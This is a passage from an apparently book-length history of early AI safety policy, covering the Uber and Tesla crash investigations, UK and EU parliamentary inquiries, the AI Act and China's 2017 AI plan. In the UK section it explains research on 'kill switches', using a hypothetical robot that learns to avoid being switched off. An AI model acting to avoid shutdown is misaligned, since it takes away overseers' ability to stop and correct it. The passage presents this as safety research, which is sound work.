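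NHTSA had closed its own investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. Working from much the same facts, NHTSA mainly asked whether the system had worked as designed, while the NTSB asked whether the design suited the people who would use it. The NTSB's question proved more useful. In March 2019 another driver using Autopilot died in a collision with a semitrailer, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings, after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's safeguards might not be enough to prevent misuse.

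### Tempe, Arizona, March 2018

Since 2014, California had required companies to get a permit to test self-driving cars and to report any crash within ten days. In December 2016, Uber started testing in San Francisco without a permit. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona, which did not require a permit.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019) as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) calls it the first US death involving a self-driving vehicle. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, which was meant to drive a mapped route by itself, with an employee at the wheel in case it failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving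 System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the system's log of the last few seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted movement | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns | None |
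| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | One-second delay before any braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Alarm, and a plan to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It calculated an object's direction from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect such people and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

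Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the crash within set limits, not if it could only make the crash less severe.

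A rough calculation suggests that without those limits the car would have hit Herzberg much more slowly than the 39 mph at which it did, or not at all. When the delay began, the car was about 23 metres from her and travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second). Police tests showed that it could slow by about 9 metres per second every second. A car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, which in this case is about 21 metres. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might not have stopped in time.

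The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results would probably have been somewhat worse.

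The operator was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up one second before the impact and braked after it. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, while competitors such as Cruise still used two. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings.

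The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed three contributing factors: Uber's "inadequate safety culture", Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs. Uber had no safety department or formal safety plan. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

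### What the investigators learned

The two investigations produced some of the best evidence of the period on how AI fails in use. The NTSB could examine the software, the operator and the company together, so it could show how a labelling error became fatal. Companies also have less reason to withhold information from the NTSB, because it does not assign blame and the law bars the use of its reports in suits for damages.

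Its most general finding, supported by decades of research in aviation, shipping and industry, was that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at noticing failures as these become rarer. Better software can therefore make the human a weaker safeguard. The same problem affects any AI system that relies on a person to step in, including the "human-supervised" weapons in the Pentagon's 2012 directive.

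Uber's earlier record had given little warning that its software could not predict the path of someone crossing mid-block. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

Crash investigations are also a limited source of knowledge, since they usually begin after somebody has died and depend on the manufacturer's help. Only Tesla could read the data from Brown's car. The NTSB learned of his death through NHTSA's investigation, which opened more than seven weeks after the crash.

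### From voluntary letters to an order

NHTSA first revised its policy in September 2017, making the guidance less demanding. It cut the 15 areas to 12, dropping privacy, ethics and registration, and stated that companies did not need its approval for their assessments. Uber submitted its first assessment in November 2018, more than seven months after Herzberg's death. A year later, the NTSB criticised the guidance for including little detail on how to achieve its goals, and NHTSA for not publishing any evaluation of the assessments. It recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and judge whether each company's safeguards were good enough. It also recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for testing and have experts review the applications.

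NHTSA did neither thing the NTSB had asked, but on 29 June 2021 it ordered 108 carmakers, suppliers and operators to report crashes. The 2016 policy had listed such an order as a possible next step. The order covered crashes involving cars at Level 2 and above if the automated system had been on within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies had to report a crash within one day of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or a pedestrian or cyclist was involved. They had to send an update after ten days. For cars at Level 3 and above, they had to report other crashes monthly. Companies that did not comply risked fines of about $23,000 a day.

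The order would have covered both Brown's death and Herzberg's. The NTSB had asked in 2017 for companies to report how many miles they drove, but the order did not require this. Without mileage, nobody can tell whether a company has many crashes because its software is dangerous or because it has a lot of cars. NHTSA enforced the order, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its reports had left out that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

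By the end of 2016, this case already rated "binding rule" on the four-level scale, but only because of state laws such as California's. Federal agencies had reached "inquiry", with two investigations of the Florida crash under way. By the end of 2021, the federal government also had a binding rule. It was the first in the cases covered so far to require companies nationwide to tell the government when their AI had been involved in an accident.

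### Whether to wait

The main argument for waiting to regulate was that delaying self-driving cars would lead to more deaths. NHTSA noted that 35,092 people had died on American roads in 2015 and that 94% of crashes could be "tied to a human choice or error". If self-driving cars could eventually prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean more than 17,000 avoidable deaths. But the 94% figure doesn't measure how many crashes self-driving cars would avoid. Brown's death, for example, would count as human error because both drivers made mistakes.

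NHTSA also lacked the evidence to write a good standard. It had no agreed way to measure how safely software drove and no repeatable test, and companies could change a car's behaviour overnight with an update. The agency considered approving each model before sale, as aviation regulators do, but aviation officials pointed out that they deal with only a few manufacturers and rarely see an entirely new airliner.

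Road testing could not quickly show whether self-driving cars were safe. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving fleet had the same death rate *r*, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a company would therefore need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

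These are good arguments against a detailed performance standard in 2016, but they don't justify leaving reports voluntary. A regulator that lacks evidence has more reason to collect it, and having to report crashes does not slow down a careful company. NHTSA could also have required companies to show how they supervised their test drivers, without first working out what makes the software safe. Voluntary assessments are least reliable for the companies that most need them, since a company without a safety department is unlikely to write a good one. Uber also faced a delay despite light regulation, because it stopped testing on public roads for nine months after the crash.

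NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, and no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle needed towing.

The promised safety benefits have begun to appear. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. On 11 November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. NHTSA had said in 2016 that self-driving cars must be able to handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, in which case the federal order would not have required a report.

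## Parliamentary inquiries in London and Brussels

Members of parliament in London and Brussels began asking about AI in general before their governments had a policy on it, whereas American road safety officials took up AI because they already regulated cars. The parliamentarians had limited power to act on what they learned. A House of Commons committee can only make recommendations, to which the government replies. The European Parliament can ask for a law, but only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can write the proposal.

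### The Commons inquiry

According to its report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, and the government could not produce one. The committee then started an inquiry in March 2016. It received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind before publishing the report on 12 October, the same day as the White House report.

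The MPs were also worried about timing. Policymakers tend to study a new technology once it is too late to influence it, but early on nobody knows how it will develop. The MPs hoped their inquiry was "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant".

### What Oxford and Cambridge told the MPs

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees. His written evidence in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* cited I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. In the 1960s Good tried to estimate the economic value of an "ultra-intelligent machine". He put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the economy at £100 billion and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect might be hugely harmful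 instead.

Price thought that people knew little more about this 50 years later, but that the incentive had changed because every step towards such a machine would now be worth money to somebody. He recommended a permanent body under the government's chief scientific adviser to monitor the long-term future of AI, since nobody knew the timetable and a single decision would not be enough. He wanted the body to deal explicitly with long-term questions, because otherwise they would always be neglected in favour of short-term ones.

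Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute appeared before the committee on 24 May. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records him telling MPs that, across several surveys, the average AI expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists. Nick Jennings, speaking for the Royal Society's group on machine learning, had just told the committee that general AI was "an extremely long way away".

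Cotton-Barratt mainly advised that rules written for the AI systems of the next few years should still work if those systems became far more capable, because such rules are hard to change later. The Future of Humanity Institute summarised this as a warning against policies that are implicitly based on a clear upper limit to what AI can do. He did not ask for regulation of advanced AI.

He also wanted more safety research. He said that research on a technology that does not exist yet is usually premature, because it is easier to study something people have built, but he made an exception for AI because its effects could be so large. When the committee's chair, Nicola Blackwood, asked whether it was too early to work on verifying such systems or whether too few people were doing it, he answered that it was mostly the second. He said it might turn out to be easy to make machines act in line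 with human interests, but he did not think anyone should assume so.

The committee used little of this. The introduction to its report quotes Stephen Hawking and others on the danger of dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The chapter on ethics and law quotes Cotton-Barratt on transparency and privacy but leaves out his dates and his remarks on alignment. The dates deserved more attention. A government would normally plan for an event that might transform society and had a 10% chance of happening within 14 years, even if the average forecast of 2040 to 2050 seemed comfortably far off.

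### Verification, transparency and the off switch

Jennings told the hearing that verification was largely manageable for a fixed program, because engineers willing to invest in the right tools could prove that it would do certain things and never do others. A program that keeps learning is harder to verify because it continues to change after it has been tested. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, told the MPs that there were "no clear paths" for verifying systems whose behaviour changes with time. Michael Osborne, an Oxford researcher, partly blamed his own field for pursuing slightly better scores on well-defined problems and treating an understanding of the resulting algorithms as secondary.

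On control, the committee pointed to a "kill switch" that DeepMind was developing with Oxford researchers. The switch is meant to keep a system from learning to avoid being switched off. In a hypothetical example, a robot earns 10 points for carrying boxes in from outside and 6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and somebody has to switch the robot off and carry it in before it earns anything. Working outside therefore earns 5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors and, in effect, to avoid being switched off.

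Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute showed in 2016 that some learning methods avoid this. These methods estimate what an action would be worth if the robot made its own best choices afterwards, so interruptions don't lower the estimate, and working outside keeps its value of 10. This solves a narrow problem, but somebody still has to notice when to press the switch.

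That is partly why the committee cared about transparency. Nobody could explain the strange move that helped AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and the program could not provide an explanation either. This hardly matters in a board game, but a patient might want reasons for a diagnosis. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory wanted investigators to be able to inspect the logic behind a system's disastrous decision, as they do after an air crash. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a system can be transparent to its programmers, its users or the general public, and that people may accept an opaque system if there is statistical evidence that it is safer.

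The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee expected the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to be of some help, saying it would create a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. Sandra Wachter and two Oxford colleagues soon argued that the binding articles contained no such right, and the question stayed open until 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice took a view more favourable to the right.

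### Too soon for rules

The MPs concluded that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but that careful scrutiny had to begin at once. The trade association techUK had warned that early legislation could stifle innovation and make Britain lose its lead. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, had wanted testing to come before rules, so that people would know more about the problems when they wrote them.

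The Law Society explained that if Parliament made no rules, judges would have to extend existing law case by case, and could do so only after someone had been harmed and gone to court. Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK expected AI would probably need something like the Civil Aviation Authority, since people trust aircraft partly because they know someone regulates aviation.

As a compromise, the committee proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would include lawyers, philosophers, engineers, companies and members of the public. It would draw up principles and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". Elsewhere in the report the committee complained about slow investment in robots, but here it allowed for the possibility that the state might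 one day have to limit how far AI went.

Several witnesses had suggested something similar. Price's centre, Cotton-Barratt's institute and two other groups proposed a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on fertility treatment in the 1980s, whose work led to a permanent regulator. But when an MP asked Cotton-Barratt about an AI ethics council, he said the data ethics council the government was already planning was about right for the time being.

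Waiting to regulate was defensible in 2016, because nobody could have written a good general rule for systems they didn't know how to verify. But the committee's argument for waiting depended on having a permanent body to watch for when waiting was no longer sensible.

### A centre for data ethics

The government replied on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. No commission followed, and ministers relied on learned societies to work out their position. In a Royal Society statement (2017), the chairs of a project on data governance welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise". When an MP asked whether the White House's recommendations applied to Britain, the business department pointed to the same project and to the Royal Society's work on machine learning (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*).

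The learned societies focused mostly on data. In June 2017 the Royal Society and the British Academy recommended a new body to oversee how organisations manage and use data. That November the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) attributed the centre partly to this recommendation. Theresa May, the prime minister, described the plan at Davos in January 2018.

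The MPs had asked for a commission on AI, and naming the body the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation instead affected its work. Its first two big reviews dealt with targeted content online and bias in algorithms. Its closest work to the committee's concern with verification was a plan, published in December 2021, for a market in AI "assurance", meaning independent checks that a system works as its seller claims. The government had intended to give the centre a basis in law but never did. It disbanded the centre's advisory board in 2023 and renamed the centre in 2024.

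### The Lords report and the strategy of 2021

The House of Lords appointed its own committee, the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in June 2017. The committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), begins with an imagined ordinary day that includes two good guesses about misuse: an MP says that somebody has copied her face into an embarrassing video, and a fraudulent email imitates the writing style of the reader's partner. The committee wanted research funders to make applicants show that they had thought about how others might misuse their work, and wanted the government to study how to protect training data from sabotage.

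The peers were much less interested in superintelligence. They wrote that they had discussed it but believed the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". Some witnesses had told them that films and newspapers were distracting the public from immediate problems. The peers also had access to the view that superintelligence was a serious risk. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes a July 2017 meeting, chaired by Rees, at which Nick Bostrom and Ed Felten, who had co-chaired the White House working group, discussed with parliamentarians how to make AI safe.

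Like the MPs, the peers thought AI-specific regulation inappropriate "at this stage". They left the subject to existing regulators and proposed five principles for a voluntary code. UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn't turn on us?* (2018) treated one of these as the main recommendation, that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. Taken literally, this principle would rule out autonomous weapons, but the government did not read it that way. The Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent", which excludes nearly any system that engineers could build. The peers complained that this definition differed from those of other countries, and the ministry said it had no plans to change it.

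The peers also recommended a global summit to agree norms for AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019. The government held a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It focused mainly on advanced AI systems, whose long-term risks the peers had played down.

The UK government's position had begun to shift before ChatGPT. In January 2021, the AI Council, an expert committee that advised ministers, published its *AI Roadmap*, with 16 recommendations for a national strategy. The National AI Strategy followed in September. Most of it was about skills, data and investment, but it also stated that the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. It assigned officials to assess long-term safety and to work with defence staff and researchers on catastrophic risks.

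This statement was unusually direct for a government in 2021, and close to what Price had asked for five years earlier. The strategy included no separate budget for the work and created no new body to do it. But ministers were building on an existing policy when they set up a well-funded AI safety team in 2023.

Britain's response had reached "inquiry" on the four-level scale by the end of 2016. It reached "commitment" by the end of 2021, because the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had staff, money and a remit that covered the safe use of AI. A 2018 act makes insurers pay when a self-driving car causes a crash, and rules from 2020 let ministers intervene in takeovers of small AI companies. I have not counted these as binding rules on AI safety, because neither required anyone to make a system safe or report its failures.

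### The European Parliament and its robots

The European Parliament started earlier, in January 2015, when its legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics and AI. Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, published a draft report on 31 May 2016. The full Parliament adopted an amended version on 16 February 2017 by more than three votes to one.

Delvaux's draft was much bolder than anything from London. *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (Cath, Wachter and colleagues, 2017) compared it with the White House and Commons reports. The draft called for a European agency for robotics and AI to advise governments and run an EU-wide register of smart robots. It also proposed compulsory insurance and a non-binding charter, with codes of conduct for engineers and research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. The designers' licence included an instruction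 to build in "kill switches".

The members kept most of this in the resolution but weakened the passage on machines overtaking people. The draft warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades" and that, if people failed to prepare, this might threaten their ability to control what they had made, and even the survival of the species. The final text states only that AI could do so "in the long-term", and omits these risks. The members may have wanted to sound less alarmist, but the draft's timescale has held up better.

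The resolution also dealt mainly with physical machines, such as driverless cars, drones and care robots. Cath and colleagues criticised the draft for leaving out AI that has no physical form. The omission looks more serious now, because language models are not robots and would not have appeared on the register.

### Electronic persons

The resolution's main legal question was who should pay when a robot causes harm. A 1985 EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, but the victim has to prove the defect. Suppose a care robot learns from hurried nurses to lift patients quickly, and then drops one. The robot may have had no defect when it left the factory, and the hospital may have used it as instructed.

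The European Parliament asked the Commission to consider two approaches to liability for harm caused by robots. Under strict liability, the victim would have to prove only that harm occurred and that the robot caused it. Under a "risk management" approach, the person best placed to reduce the risk would pay. Insurance and a compensation fund would support either approach.

The resolution also asked the Commission to study a more radical long-term option of giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. Delvaux compared this status to the legal personality of a company, which can own money and be sued without being human. On that view, electronic personhood is a convenient legal device and does not imply that robots have feelings or deserve rights.

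Nathalie Nevejans, a French lawyer, criticised the idea of legal personhood for robots in a study the European Parliament had commissioned. In April 2018 she and more than 150 other experts signed an open letter against it. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do and wrongly compared them to companies, which are directed by people.

The practical objection is that a robot's fund may not cover the damage it causes. If a manufacturer puts €100,000 into the fund, the robot causes €1 million of damage, and only the robot is liable, the victim loses €900,000. The manufacturer, which could have made the robot safer, loses nothing beyond its €100,000. Parliament could prevent this by requiring a larger fund or keeping the manufacturer liable as well. But then the compensation would come from the fund and the manufacturer, and it is hard to see what the electronic person would add.

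The Commission agreed to examine liability but did not take up electronic personhood. Its liability panel concluded in 2019 that such personhood was unnecessary because the law could attribute harm to existing people and organisations. Parliament changed its position in October 2020, stating that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU did later update its liability rules, adopting a new product liability directive in 2024 that treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026.

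### From guidelines to a draft law

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, set out seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability. The guidelines were voluntary. They mentioned AGI and superintelligence only in a footnote, as long-term concerns that many people considered unrealistic.

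Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, publicly called the result "ethics washing". He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons and systems that people can no longer understand or control. Other members objected to the term, and the final text called them "critical concerns". His complaint described the guidelines fairly, but they did not become a substitute for law. *All that glitters is not gold* describes them and their accompanying checklist as the initial trigger for the AI Act.

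Ursula von der Leyen, who became the Commission's president in December 2019, had promised AI legislation within her first 100 days. In February 2020 the Commission instead published a white paper, a consultation document that proposed binding rules only for "high-risk" uses. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation, was by then studying a possible treaty on AI. The Commission published its proposal for an AI Act, with four tiers of risk, on 21 April 2021.

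| Tier | Examples in the 2021 proposal | What the law would require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by public authorities; manipulation that causes physical or psychological harm | A ban |
| High | Software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or controls a power supply; safety parts of machines | Risk management, good data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security, checked before sale |
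| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | Nothing new |

Companies could check most high-risk systems themselves. They would have to enter many of them in a public EU database and report serious incidents. The largest fines would be €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The database resembled the register Delvaux had wanted, but covered software as well as robots. Military systems were exempt.

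The tiers are attractive because a spam filter does not need the same scrutiny as a program that decides who gets a job. But they depend on knowing what a system is for. The Commission had modelled the proposal on EU product safety law, under which the maker of a lift or a toy states the product's intended purpose and the regulator judges the risk from that. A general-purpose model such as GPT-3 has no single purpose. Its developer could sell it as a tool for producing text, a purpose that fell into none of the high-risk categories.

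If a recruitment firm then used the model to rank applicants, the firm would be legally required to document training data it had never seen and fix faults in a model it could not alter. The developer could do both but might have no legal duty to. GPT-3 had been available for ten months when the proposal came out, so the gap was already visible, and the Future of Life Institute pointed it out that August. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the EU's Council, where national governments negotiate laws, suggested text that would have made the exemption explicit.

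The final Act, adopted in 2024, added duties for all developers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained them, and required those with the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

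At the end of 2016 the EU's response rated "inquiry" because of the working group and Delvaux's draft. Five years later it rated "commitment" because the EU was funding research on trustworthy AI, including about €12 million for TAILOR, a network that studied safety and robustness among other subjects. An enacted AI Act would have earned a higher rating, but in December 2021 it was still a proposal.

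## China's national AI plan of 2017

On 20 July 2017, China's State Council (the country's cabinet) published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Most of it is about how China would catch up with the leading countries in AI and then overtake them. According to *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), a study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the plan was also the first document in which the Chinese government outlined measures for AI safety.

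### Targets to 2030

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese policy, gives targets for three stages.

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
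| 2025 | World-leading in some fields | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws; ability to assess and control AI "security" |
| 2030 | The world's "primary" centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, norms and policies |

Ding cites an estimate that the core industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the first target required it to grow tenfold in three years. The targets for law and ethics were not numerical, and the State Council gave safety work no separate budget. China issued ethical principles before the 2020 deadline. By the end of 2025 it had binding rules for particular uses of AI but no general AI law.

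### What the drafters wrote about risk

The plan lists four problems that AI might cause: changes in employment, difficulties for law and social theory, violations of privacy, and strains in international relations. It mentions accidents only later, in a chapter on supporting measures.

That chapter calls for research on civil and criminal liability, and for a system to trace who is responsible when something goes wrong. It calls for officials to speed up safety laws for driverless cars and service robots, the uses closest to market. It also calls for a code of conduct for designers, assessments of AI's potential hazards, and "solutions for emergencies in complex AI scenarios".

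The plan called for two tiers of supervision, one holding designers accountable and the other overseeing how people used the product. Officials would develop tests of a system's complexity, uncertainty and interpretability, and promote security certification. They would set up an early-warning mechanism, study AI's effects on national security and state secrets, and punish companies that abused data or invaded privacy. Much of the testing agenda would have been familiar to engineers at the White House's 2016 workshop in Pittsburgh.

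The plan's closest reference to loss of control is "robot alienation", which it lists among topics for international cooperation. The phrase presumably means machines that no longer serve the people who made them. The plan does not explain it or discuss superintelligence.

The plan also presented AI as a means of keeping order. It said AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and would be irreplaceable in "effectively maintaining social stability". It called for better video analysis, biometric identification and "intelligent security and police products". The plan treated tracking a population's mood as a benefit of AI, though a Western safety researcher might well have listed it among the dangers. It also called for civilian AI to reach the armed forces quickly, for uses including command decisions, and set no limits on autonomous weapons.

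### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". DigiChina's translators wrote "safe, reliable, and controllable" in one passage of the plan and "secure and controllable" in two others, though the Chinese has *anquan* each time. Anyone who reads only the English may therefore see a distinction that is not in the Chinese. The "security" that officials were to assess by 2025 could equally be translated as "safety". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns readers of its translation of a draft Chinese AI law that it chose between the two words case by case. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) uses "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear.

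"Controllable" is ambiguous too. To an engineer it means that an operator can stop the machine, but an official can use it to mean that China does not depend on foreigners for the parts. A 2018 white paper on AI security, excerpted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), calls for "secure and controllable" sensors, chips and basic algorithms to end a foreign "stranglehold". Sheehan thinks that when senior leaders promised "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI in these years, they mostly meant national security and sovereign control.

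This makes it hard to compare China with other countries. Counting every document about AI *anquan* as a document about AI safety would greatly overstate China's interest in accidents, but ignoring them all would miss some real engineering. The same problem arose in December 2024, when major Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western developers agreed on safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) replied that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to official standards on AI *anquan*. Those standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Singer may still be right about what the companies' engineers worry about, but the pledge is weak evidence for it.

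### Chinese policy before the plan

Chinese policy documents from 2011 to 2016 contained very little about risks from AI. The most relevant is the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, which four government agencies issued in May 2016 and CSET translated. The agencies wanted an AI market on the scale of 100 billion yuan by 2018. They also asked for cybersecurity services, privacy standards and better safety management for drones, but did not discuss what might go wrong with AI itself.

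Diplomacy was the one exception. In a position paper for the December 2016 review conference in Geneva, China supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, like the existing one on blinding lasers.

Chinese researchers took little part in the Western debate. Ding counted three people at Chinese institutions, all in Hong Kong, among the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed the open letter on autonomous weapons. Andrew Ng, then at the search company Baidu, was the only one of more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference who worked for a Chinese institution.

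The computer scientist Yunhe Pan, who championed "AI 2.0", was not worried about superintelligence. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) quoted Stephen Hawking's warning about the end of the human race only as an example of the attention AI was getting. He thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years, whereas the White House was prepared to rule this out for only 20.

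### Did AlphaGo prompt the plan?

Work on the plan began before AlphaGo beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie in May 2017, though accounts of the plan often start with that match. The government had already added AI to its list of scientific "megaprojects" in February, and the State Council completed the plan on 8 July, only about six weeks after the match. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, describes AlphaGo's victory as China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race.

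There is better evidence that AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 influenced the plan. Two professors who advised on the plan called the match a Sputnik moment and said it made officials reconsider their AI strategy, according to a New York Times report that Ding cites. He adds that Chinese web searches for "artificial intelligence" had their largest spike of the year right after the match, and that military thinkers held a workshop in April on what it meant for command decisions. The searches are evidence only of public interest. The professors' account is much stronger evidence because they were involved, though they were recalling a motive after the event.

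The argument for American influence rests mostly on timing and resemblance. Searches also jumped in October 2016, when the White House published its first AI report, and the analysts Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania noticed similarities between the American reports and the Chinese plan. Ding takes this seriously but warns of "mirror-imaging", the assumption that other governments react to events as one's own would. China's May 2016 plan did not discuss AI's own risks, while its July 2017 plan dealt with liability, testing and jobs, all of which the White House had covered in between. The American reports may therefore have influenced the sections on governance more than the ambition to lead. The drafters could also have taken the governance topics from Britain or the EU.

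Ding accepts that AlphaGo was a turning point but disputes that China's AI planning began in 2017. He traces the plan's methods, including megaprojects and an emphasis on home-grown technology, to a national science plan of 2006. The agencies' plan of May 2016 implemented a State Council document of July 2015, which was issued eight months before Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo. Pan mentioned AlphaGo as one example among several and thought the new stage of AI was driven mainly by the spread of the internet, sensors and big data. His view carries some weight because he later headed the plan's 27-member advisory committee, as CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* records. AlphaGo probably moved AI up the agenda and sped up a policy that China would have had anyway.

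### A bid for dominance or a development plan

Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) reported the plan under the headline "China declares AI war with U.S.". The plan's text gives some support for this reading. It called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set the goals of gaining a first-mover advantage for China and occupying the technology's "commanding heights". American officials soon used the plan to argue for a U.S. AI strategy.

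Wang Zhigang, China's vice minister of science and technology, presented the plan as a step in "innovation-driven development" (Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017)). Ding also considered economic benefit the main immediate motive. On his rough index of AI capability, China scored 17 and the United States 33. He described ministries, cities and companies competing for influence over AI rather than acting under central command. The plan's translators took its ambitions seriously but noted that regulation and ethics were already a major topic (DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017)).

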